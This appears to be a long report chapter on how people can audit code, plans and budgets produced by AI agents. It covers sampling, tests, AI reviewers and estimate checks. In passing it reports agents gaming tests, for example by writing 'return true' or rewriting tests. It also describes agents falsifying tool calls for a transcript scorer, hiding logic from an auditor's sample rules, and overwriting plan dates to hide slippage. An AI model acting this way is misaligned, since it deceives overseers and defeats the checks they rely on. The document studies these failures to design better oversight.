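A random sample is poor protection against a single disastrous change. If one of the 9,800 ordinary changes makes an error page display patients' phone numbers, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. By the formula, a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 changes requires a sample of nearly 30,000, three times the month's total. Auditors can instead examine every change of a dangerous type, as with the 200 sensitive ones, but this works only for dangers that somebody foresaw. The error page involves no payments, access rights or deletion, so it wouldn't be among the 200. Some actions are also too harmful to leave to a later check and need approval beforehand.

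Reading more changes may not help an auditor find a fault that many agents share. Suppose the clinic's agents all use the same instruction file, which wrongly states that patients may move an appointment up to 12 hours before it starts. If this affects 3% of changes, a sample of 299 will almost certainly include several affected changes. But the figure of 598 for an auditor who recognises half of all faults applies only if she has a fresh chance of recognising the fault in each faulty change. Here, she will miss it every time if she doesn't know that the limit is 24 hours. If there is a 50% chance that she knows, her chance of finding the fault can't rise above 50%, however many changes she reads.

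One remedy is to have somebody with different knowledge, such as a receptionist, check part of the sample. Another is to record which model, prompt and instruction file produced each change, so that an auditor who finds one fault can search everything from the same source. Adams and colleagues describe controls of this kind for Meta's standard prompts. A prompt's changes can be merged without human review only if the prompt has gone 60 days without a production incident and has had few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also limits how many changes each prompt can make in a day and can permanently block a prompt that has caused an incident.

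These controls have limits too. A clean history may only mean that nobody noticed the faults, and the daily limit of 2,000 for the most trusted prompts still allows one mistake to be repeated many times. Prompts that run on the same model may also share its faults. Sampling each source separately takes a lot of reading, since 299 changes from each of 20 sources adds up to 5,980 changes.

Changes that are each sound can also cause harm in combination. Suppose one change lets family members share a phone number, and another lets replies from a verified number take effect without confirmation. Together they allow a mother's reply to move her son's appointment without anyone asking whose appointment she meant. A random sample of 299 out of 10,000 changes has less than a 0.1% chance of including both, and a reader who judges them one at a time might approve both anyway. Nobody can check every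 combination either, since 10,000 changes form about 50 million pairs.

The PCAOB defines audit risk to include misstatements that matter only "in combination with other misstatements", and financial auditors can add up small errors in pounds or dollars. Software faults can't be added up, so the closest equivalent is to group changes that affect the same data or task, examine each group together, and test the assembled release. The auditor will still miss interactions between changes in different groups unless her tests trigger them. Risk scores may not help much either, because they are based on past incidents, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several were merged close together.

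Finally, agents may learn what the auditor selects. If she always reads changes in the payments folder, an agent can put payment logic elsewhere. It could do this without intending to deceive her if its training or instructions reward quick approval. People already respond to selection rules. In Paraspatki and colleagues' trial, code authors could see the warning and often reworked a change until its score fell below the threshold. Many of these changes probably did become safer, but an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a change became safer or just scored lower. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also falsified tool calls because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

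The remedy is to draw the sample at random after the work is finished, using a method the agents can't read or influence, and to give every change some chance of selection. The auditor can also check whether an unusual number of changes score just below the threshold. The drawback of secrecy is that authors who can't see why a change looks risky can't fix it before review. Random selection also doesn't help the auditor recognise a well-hidden fault. In the worked month, if an agent hides one faulty change among the 9,800, the auditor has a 3% chance of opening it. If it hides 50, she has a 79% chance of opening at least one.

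## Tests, monitors and AI reviewers as evidence

An auditor can read only a sample of the changes, so her conclusion about the rest depends on automated checks such as tests, monitors that watch the running system, and reviewing agents. The clinic's auditor guessed that her project's checks would miss half of all serious faults. She can improve on that guess by finding out what each check can detect.

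### A test that passes on broken code

Every test needs a way to decide whether the program's result is right. Software researchers call this the oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is the test-oracle problem. Without a reliable oracle, a check can run without error and still not show that the intended outcome happened.

The clinic's test sends a reply 23 hours before an appointment and checks that the appointment doesn't move. A program that never moves any appointment would pass. Agents do take such shortcuts. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that agents at StrongDM, a security software company he co-founded, passed narrow tests by writing "return true", which makes code report success whatever happens.

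Fault seeding means breaking the program on purpose to see whether any test fails. Mutation testing automates this with a tool that makes many small changes to the code, each producing a "mutant", and runs the tests on every mutant. The table shows four faults planted in the clinic's rule, which allows a move if at least 24 hours remain.

| Planted fault | Test at 23 hours only | With a second test at 48 hours | With a third test at exactly 24 hours |
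|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 12 hours | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| No appointment ever moves | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The limit is 36 hours | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The rule requires more than 24 hours | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The three tests together catch every planted fault, but they could still be incomplete. Mutation testing only alters existing code, so it can't reveal that the agent left something out, such as code to ask whose appointment to move when a mother and son share a phone. It also can't show whether 24 hours is the limit the clinic wanted.

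The auditor can use the same technique to improve on her 50% guess for control risk. Suppose she plants 40 faults in a copy of the project and the usual tests and reviews stop 28. The estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The estimate applies only to faults like the ones she planted, and real faults may be harder to spot.

Failing tests can mislead too. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes software that writes tests meant to fail if a proposed change introduces a fault. Some fail because the change deliberately altered the program's behaviour. Meta uses several language models to compare each failure with the apparent intent of the change. In an evaluation of 600 failures, the models were right over 98% of the time when they were most confident that a failure was a false alarm, which cut human checking by about 70%. But the models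 have to infer the intent, so a change that faithfully carries out a misread request could look intended.

### What a proof settles

A test tries particular inputs, whereas a machine-checked proof covers every input the specification allows. Someone first states in a formal language what the program must do. A person or an agent then writes a proof that the code does it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it or trust its author, which is very useful when an agent can write 10,000 lines of proof overnight.

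People still have to read the specification. Suppose it requires that an appointment never change if the reply arrives less than 24 hours beforehand. The program that never moves anything satisfies this for every possible input, just as it passed the first test. If the clinic adds that an earlier reply must move "the sender's appointment", a formal specification has to define that phrase, perhaps as the earliest appointment under the sender's phone number. The agent can then prove the program correct, but a mother's reply will still move her son's appointment if his comes first. A receptionist would probably object to that definition if somebody explained it in plain words.

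A proof also rests on assumptions, for example that the clock is right and the database stores what it receives. The auditor should ask for a list of these assumptions and confirm that the agent proved the statement it claims to have proved.

### A platform whose operator could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person who depended almost entirely on automated checks. She ran a platform that coding agents had built for her. She had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it alone. The platform helped a real healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll, and ran access control and backups in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account, where possible, with six months of project records.

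Her workflow grew by trial and error. Each session started fresh, so the main coding agent began by rereading a project rulebook and the current task lists. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, and the change had to pass the project's tests. A second agent, with no access to the first one's conversation, then reviewed the change. Finally, the operator tried the feature on a private staging copy and decided whether to release it. The agents could not reach live data.

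She sometimes asked fresh agents to audit wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which saw the others' answers. After confirming a fault, she had an agent fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and add a test where appropriate. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which to keep. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The project checked its tests by recreating the failures they were supposed to catch.

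Ferris and Bonilla compared the accumulated checks with three published lists of common security weaknesses and the security rule of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), although nobody had consulted these references while the checks were being built up. That is a good result for an operator without training, though the models may have learned from the same public lists. However, the comparison shows only that a relevant check existed for each of the 69 items, and some of the project's checks turned out not to work.

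Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate events had occurred but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 88 of 100 checks pass and ten never run, this method gives a pass rate of 98% instead of 88%. In the most damaging incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it.

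The operator could judge a page or workflow by trying it on the staging copy. The clearest failures were in places she couldn't see, where she had to rely on reports from software. Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these failures, which an auditor can turn into questions about any check.

| Question | Failure in the case | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check measure the outcome or only a stand-in for it? | Backup monitors tracked intermediate events | A restored backup, with the patient records counted |
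| What shows that the check ran? | An audit stopped without an alarm | A dated entry for each run and an alarm if one is missing |
| Do missing results stay in the total? | The pass rate ignored checks without a result | The number of checks expected, run and passed |
| How much harm can the check do if it is wrong? | A monitor repeatedly "repaired" healthy work | A limit on automatic repairs before a person must look |

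Silent failures may be especially common in agents' code. *AIRA* (2026) used its own inspection rules to check for code that hides failures, for instance by carrying on after an error as if nothing had happened. The rules flagged 0.435 serious cases per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 per file in 955 matched human-written files.

The case involves one operator on one platform, and the operator helped create the process she was describing. There was no comparison project, so nobody can tell whether her workflow reduced the number of faults. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may have shared its blind spots.

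### What happens when projects add reviewing agents

GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tracks 689 maintainers, the people who decide what to merge into open-source projects, before and after Copilot Reviewer first appeared in their reviews. The paper compares them with maintainers who had not yet used the tool, including 1,902 who never did during the study. The data cover March 2024 to February 2026 and come from projects written mainly in Python.

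After Copilot Reviewer arrived, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human contributors submitted more changes in the first month but later submitted fewer than the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. This fits the weak association Newman and colleagues found between using AI review and struggling to keep up.

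Copilot's effect on merge speed depended on who had submitted the pull request. At any given moment, an open pull request from a human account was 4.2% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from an automated account was 21.5% less likely.

The study is limited evidence about agent-written code because most of the automated accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules. Maintainers also didn't receive Copilot at random. Copilot is more likely to appear for the first time in a busy month, so work that was already on its way could be wrongly attributed to it. In one robustness check, the standard error for human pull requests is larger than the estimate, although the table marks the result as highly significant. The researchers also didn't measure faults, so faster merges could reflect better code or less careful approval.

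Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 reviewed pull requests from a collection of agent-written code. They compared the outcomes of pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on, excluding any with a formal approval or rejection.

| Outcome | Only AI reviewers (281) | Only human reviewers (1,176) |
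|---|---|---|
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for useful comments in the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviews and were closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained words connected with serious problems, such as crashes, security or performance. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were signal. They conclude that noisy reviews contribute to pull requests being abandoned.

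The data don't establish that, because they include no measure of signal for the merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. A keyword count can also treat a valuable comment, such as "this moves the wrong patient's appointment", as noise. And some pull requests may have received neither human review nor a merge because nobody wanted the change. The data support only the narrower finding that agent-written changes with only AI comments often don't get merged.

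### How many faults reviewing agents catch

To measure whether reviewing agents find faults, researchers need code changes they already know to be right or wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models to review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Every change had passed the original tests for its task. After applying stricter tests and later checking each label, the researchers classed 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct.

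At high effort, a setting that lets the model do more work before answering, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%), Sonnet 5.5 accepted 27 and Haiku 5.5 accepted 28. All three accepted more at low effort. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct changes at any setting. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as in the larger collection of Django changes, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of those Opus accepts at high effort would be correct. That makes Opus useful as a filter, but an auditor couldn't rely on its approval alone.

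At low effort, Opus approved some changes with almost no checking. It accepted 18 without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong. An auditor whose log stored only verdicts could not tell these approvals from careful reviews.

The 45% may exaggerate the problem. According to a later analysis by an AI model, only six of the 55 wrong changes had task descriptions that clearly required the behaviour the stricter test checked, and 32 had descriptions that did not require it. Some apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses AI review to control what enters a codebase, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures of AI review.

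Chip design shows the opposite pattern. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of code that describes hardware circuits. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faults. The twelve together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faults 59 times. One possible reason is that they judged single modules, which are easier to compare with a specification than a change spread across a large program. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reviewer's error rate on one kind of work will hold for another.

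An AI reviewer can also correctly reject code but give the wrong explanation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o described the symptom of a fault correctly in at least 94% of the cases compared, but identified the type of fault in only 58% to 71%. An agent that follows a wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing.

### Two reviewers, the same mistake

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

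*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16).

Several studies have measured how strongly models' errors correlate, but on tasks other than code review. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten models that chose the better of two AI answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine models on a labelling task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check information about products for sale. The last column applies their correlations to the two reviewers who each miss 20%.

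| Measured among | Correlation | Faults both reviewers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 7.3% |
| Different model families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Nine models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 10.3% |
| Same model family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12.5% |

Adding reviewers to a panel helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of *n* reviewers is equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

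Choosing a reviewer model from another company helps in some studies but does not make the two models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were older models, but the pattern suggests that more accurate reviewers may not be more independent.

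Evidence from code also suggests that models share mistakes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) had five models review 150 code samples, and none of the five found anything in 19 of them. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models the same programming tasks and found the same kinds of security weakness in the same places. People share mistakes too. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

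An AI reviewer's errors may be correlated with those of the agent that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Two products can run on the same underlying model, and one product can offer several models, so this isn't an exact count of cases where a model reviewed its own code. The study didn't measure how many errors the reviewers shared with the agents that wrote the code.

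AI models can find some flaws in their own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked each model to look for vulnerabilities in its own code. The models identified 70 of 89, or 79%. Every item was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms. The test also covered only security weaknesses, which a reviewer can recognise from the code alone, unlike a misread request. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

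Checking against different evidence may therefore help more than having another model read the same files. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks against independent sources approved 22.9%. The figures are second-hand, but it is plausible that the independent sources made the difference. For the clinic, a receptionist's example of two patients who share a phone could expose a mistake that five reviewing agents all make.

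### The case for no human code review

In July 2025, McCarthy and two colleagues started a team at StrongDM whose rules say that people must not write or review code. Ordinary tests proved unreliable, because an agent could rewrite a test to match the code or write trivial code that passed it. The team switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. It uses a language model to judge the results and estimates what fraction of runs would probably satisfy the user.

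The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Its agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failure modes that would be dangerous to try on the live services.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment on a product for its own staff and a few outside testers. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team that began with three engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months and produced about a million lines of code, all written by agents. People could review the changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. Automated rules limited which parts of the program could depend on which others, and the error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix a violation.

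These accounts support a serious argument for relying less on human code review and more on scenarios and automated review. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, while three people work about 2,600 hours in five months. Even careful reviewers miss many faults, and tired ones miss more. An hour spent writing a good scenario can protect every later version of the code, whereas an hour of reading protects only the change under review. A team can also plant faults to measure how many its scenarios catch, which few teams do with human reviewers. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reverts did not rise as automated review replaced much of the human review.

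A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine instructions. After FORTRAN, an early programming language, made this practical in 1957, checking every instruction by hand became less and less realistic. Ferris and Bonilla describe the methods that replaced it: mathematical proofs, standard test suites, checks of individual translations, and random programs used to expose disagreements between compilers. Hardly any programmer now reads a compiler's output, and nobody considers this careless. On this view, people can safely stop reading code written by agents as well.

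### Where the compiler comparison breaks down

A compiler translates a language with a defined meaning. If two compilers turn the same valid source code into programs that behave differently, and the language allows only one result, at least one compiler is wrong. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 compiler bugs with randomly generated programs, largely by looking for such disagreements. But if two agents receive the clinic's two-sentence request, one may move the mother's appointment and the other her son's, and the request doesn't specify enough to show which agent is wrong.

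Another difference from a compiler is that an agent can often rewrite its own test suite. Keeping scenarios outside the codebase is a good safeguard, provided the agents have no permission to change them. The auditor can verify that from the access settings and logs.

People also trust compilers because they are used so widely. Millions of programs go through the same compiler, so fixing a bug that one person reports helps everyone who uses it. An agent writes something new for each request, so its good record on earlier requests is weaker evidence about the next one.

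Most importantly, programmers who trust a compiler still read the source code, which states precisely what the program should do. If they stop reading that too, something equally precise has to replace it. The comparison with compilers therefore works best where such a statement already exists. The Bun port came close, because the old program defined how the new one should behave. A formal specification can also serve this purpose, but the clinic's two sentences are not precise enough.

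StrongDM tries to fill the gap with scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the copies of outside services. The objection may go too far, since StrongDM says people define the system's intent and the scenarios it must handle. But McCarthy also mentions synthetic scenarios and doesn't state how many of them a person has read. An AI judge may share the coding agent's misunderstanding of what users want. And if the team's copy of Slack behaves differently from the real service, a program can pass every scenario and still fail in use. Periodically sending the same requests to both would expose some of those differences.

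OpenAI's team still relied on people for some checking. Lopopolo reports that human testing of the product became the bottleneck as the agents produced more, and that engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work. He defends merging quickly because mistakes take little effort to correct, while waiting holds up the work. That is reasonable for an internal tool with a few hundred users, but much less so for the clinic, which can correct its code in minutes but can't undo a patient's missed appointment. He also writes that nobody knows yet how well the design of such a system will hold up over years, and cautions against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment.

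OpenAI sells the agents that its team used, and both accounts come from people who led or took part in the work. Neither account includes the number of faults that reached users. Both teams could test their position with little effort by planting known faults in the code and publishing how many their scenarios and reviewing agents caught.

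## Auditing plans, schedules and budgets

An auditor can't test a plan by running it before it is carried out, the way people test a program before release. A plan also depends on forecasts, such as how long the wiring will take and what it will cost, which the auditor can't confirm in advance.

Suppose the clinic is moving to a new building because patients in wheelchairs can't get into the old one. An agent drafts a plan with forty tasks, an opening date of 1 September and a budget of £400,000. The auditor has to judge whether the plan meets its stated constraints, such as installing the phones after the wiring, whether its estimates are credible, and whether it serves its purpose. An agent could meet the deadline and the budget, with sound estimates, but defeat the plan's purpose by postponing the wheelchair ramp until next year.

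### What software can check

Ordinary scheduling software can confirm that no task starts before the tasks it depends on have finished, that nobody has booked the only electrician for two rooms on the same morning, and that the budget lines add up to the stated total. It can check every task, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them.

Researchers in automated planning use a stricter version of this check. They describe each action in a formal language by listing what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. Unloading a fridge, for instance, requires the van to be at the new building with the fridge inside. A validator such as VAL then steps through the plan and checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the final state meets the goal.

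*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. The paper proposed pairing the model with external checkers for matters such as the order of actions, timing and resources. The model suggests a plan, the checkers report faults, and the model tries again until every correctness checker accepts the plan. With VAL as the checker, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds on block-stacking puzzles, and to 70% on delivery problems.

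In this design, an expert helps write the formal rules once for each kind of problem, and the user fills gaps in the request once for each problem, so nobody has to inspect every draft. An auditor with little time can read the rules carefully once and rely on them for many plans. But if nobody entered a rule that vaccines must stay cold, the checkers will accept a plan that leaves the vaccine fridge unplugged overnight.

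Models have since become much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers still ran every plan through the plan validator VAL, because a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. They left for later work planning with durations and numerical quantities, which make up most of a schedule or budget.

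*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested scheduling more directly. It gave 13 models problems written in ordinary language, without access to scheduling software. On project schedules where each activity had a fixed length, the best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied every constraint on only 57% of the easy problems, 23% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Changing the order in which a problem listed its constraints also changed how many of them the models broke.

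The difficulty seems to come from combining constraints. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) found that strong models were almost perfect when only the order of tasks mattered, but often failed when downtime, time windows and exclusive use of resources interacted. *PeakBench* (2026) describes a related fault, in which the steps follow a valid order but exceed available capacity when they run in parallel.

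An agent that can call a scheduling program should do much better than these models did alone, and newer models may too. But checking a schedule is far easier than finding one, so an auditor has little reason to skip the check, no matter how the agent made the schedule.

### Whether the estimates are credible

A schedule can pass every software check described above even when its tasks are unlikely to all finish on time. Suppose ten of the clinic's tasks follow one another and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, each task would need about a 99% chance. Tasks that run side by side have the same problem. If three contractors must all finish before a safety inspection, and each independently has a 90% chance of being on time, the inspection has only about a 73% chance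 of starting on time.

Delays are rarely independent, since one slow landlord can hold up several tasks. This raises the chance that nothing runs late above 35%, but it also raises the chance that many tasks run late together. Spare days in the schedule can absorb some delays, so the auditor should ask how many spare days the agent included and what it based that number on.

She can also compare the agent's past forecasts with what happened. If an agent gave ten tasks a 90% chance each of finishing on time and only six did, its forecasts were probably too optimistic. If the forecasts were accurate and delays were independent, six or fewer would finish on time in only about 1% of cases. This test works only if the agent stated a probability or range before the work began, because an estimate like "about five days" is hard to score.

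### Methods from large projects

Governments and large companies have audited plans from above for decades, mostly with the four methods below.

| Method | Inputs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-gate review | Current plan, spending so far, risks and results | Continue, rework or stop |
| Independent cost estimate | The project's description and data, priced by people outside it | Accept the project's own estimate or explain the difference |
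| Reference-class forecast | Estimated and actual costs of similar past projects | How much to add to the estimate |
| Independent verification and validation | Requirements, designs and test results | Whether the work meets its specification and its users' needs |

Reviewers at a stage gate can judge a project only on the evidence they receive. In *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal spending, examined the Department of Energy's rules for large projects. It found that a 2010 order required an independent cost estimate for projects costing at least $100 million, before the department approved the baseline and again before construction. But the order required none of GAO's other 11 recommended steps, such as an analysis of risk and uncertainty. Good evidence that gates improve results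 seems scarce, partly because an organisation that puts all its large projects through gates has no comparison group.

An independent cost estimate is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions. If the agent estimates £400,000 for the clinic's move and an outside surveyor estimates £480,000, comparing the two line by line may show that the agent assumed the old wiring could stay. A second agent running on the same model might make the same assumption. Leotta (2019) reports that government programmes typically ignored risk when estimating and failed to cross-check their methods. By then, GAO had used its cost guide in more than 100 reviews, and Leotta credits those reviews with improving agencies' policies. Better policies may lead to better estimates, but they are weaker evidence of the reviews' value than a fall in overruns would be.

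Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the results of similar projects, ignoring most details of the plan. Suppose the clinic's auditor finds 20 comparable moves, 16 of which cost no more than 30% above their estimates. To have roughly an 80% chance of staying within budget, the clinic would need to set aside £520,000 instead of £400,000. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes how researchers calculate such additions for British transport projects by comparing final costs with the estimates at successive approval points.

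This method has the best evidence of the four. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the UK, which made the method mandatory in 2003, beat its target for the probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States fell short of its target by 17%. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and a larger budget is easier to stay within. The result supports the claim that the method makes budgets more realistic, but it doesn't show that projects became cheaper.

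Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg, the method's leading advocate, emphasises optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. His critic Peter Love considers these explanations overplayed (Forster, 2018, *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*). An auditor can use the record of past overruns without settling that dispute. Finding comparable projects is a bigger problem, because few organisations have a long record of projects planned by agents, and a new model may not repeat its predecessor's errors. Projects run by people are a reasonable starting point, particularly for steps that agents can't speed up, such as waiting for a landlord's approval.

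In independent verification and validation, a team outside the project checks the project's work throughout. Verification compares the work with its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the users' needs. The team should have its own budget and not report to the project's manager. NASA has run a programme of this kind for its most critical software since 1993. Such teams can count the faults they find, but they cannot easily tell how many the project's own checks would have caught later. For the clinic, validation could be as simple as asking a patient who uses a wheelchair to read the plan, since the patient might notice at once that the ramp is missing.

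### How agents perform as planners

Most recent studies put agents in simulated projects. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real work. It has 11 projects, including a refinancing, an interior design and a financial investigation, all rebuilt from real materials with 13 experts. Each project had several stages, and the agents had to build on their own earlier files as new documents and comments from simulated clients arrived. The best of seven systems, using Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on the final package.

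Every system scored lower on the final package than on the separate tasks, by 11 to 19 points on average. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the final score added criteria for whether the files were consistent and whether the client could use the whole package. But the files did contain contradictions. In one project, a closing memo and a task register contradicted each other about what was currently blocking the work. In another, the decision register still listed as active a design decision that the agent should have replaced. An auditor who read each file separately could miss both faults.

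In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models each ran a simulated software company three times. The agents set prices, bought advertising and paid for research over 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Only three models finished with more than that, even in their best run. A simple set of fixed rules earned $15.8 million, more than any model, but the researchers had tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and kept the best, which real managers can't do.

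Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. GPT-5.5 held $6.6 million partway through the simulation but ended its best run with $33,000. A real project happens only once, so one good result is weak evidence that the agent planned well, and a healthy balance halfway through may be a poor guide to the final one. Forecasts may be more informative. Every week, each agent predicted its cash four weeks ahead, and in the first weeks two of the strongest models made much smaller errors than three of the weakest. That comparison covers only five models, but an auditor could start scoring such forecasts long before a project ends.

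*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 as a manager that assigned work to AI agents and simulated people in 20 workflows. One version assigned every task at the start, while another decided what to do next as the work progressed. The first version scored higher on completing goals (0.50 against 0.31) but lower on obeying constraints (0.48 against 0.59). An auditor who looked only at completed goals would have preferred the version that was worse at obeying constraints.

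None of these three studies measured what a human supervisor would have caught. Anghel and Cioara (2026) reviewed 30 papers in *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* and judged the research to be exploratory. One of those papers compared a project plan by GPT-4, a model now several generations old, with a human manager's. GPT-4 produced broad coverage in a consistent format, while the manager showed better judgement about the particular situation. There is therefore very little evidence on how well people supervise agents that plan non-software projects.

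### The extra records a plan needs

The audit file for a plan needs four records beyond those for a code change. The entries here are invented for the clinic's move.

| Record | Entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The landlord will approve the wiring by 1 June. Source: his email of 4 May. | Check the source, and find every estimate that changes if he is late |
| Rejected options | Moving in two stages would cost £35,000 more but keep one treatment room open. | Ask the clinic whether the saving is worth closing for a week |
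| Forecast ranges | Wiring: 5 to 9 days, with 80% confidence. Actual time: 11 days. | Score the agent's forecasts |
| Reason for each replanning | 12 June: opening moved to 15 September because the wiring ran late. Practice manager approved. | Tell a response to new facts from a quietly lowered target |

The agent should write these entries before it acts, because an explanation written afterwards may only justify what it did. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could not edit a project until they had written a plan listing each change, the reason for it and how they would validate it. A clinic could require such a plan before its agent changes the schedule.

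The file must also keep the original dates and costs. If the agent replaces 1 September with 15 September everywhere, the project will appear to have finished on time. Such losses are more likely in long projects because agents work from summaries of what they did earlier. In *CEO-Bench*, the software cleared each agent's action history from its working context every simulated week and left the agent a memory file it could edit. An auditor who had just that file would see only the reasons the agent chose to keep, so the clinic should store every version of the plan where the agent can't change it.

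## What the auditor must understand, and how to test it

An auditor with complete records and a well-chosen sample can still approve a faulty release if she doesn't recognise the fault when she sees it. People used to learn to recognise faults by doing the work themselves. If agents do that work instead, future auditors will have to learn some other way.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated the operators' routine work, leaving them to watch the system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this took away the practice they needed to do either.

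Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operating knowledge fades too, and people gain it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

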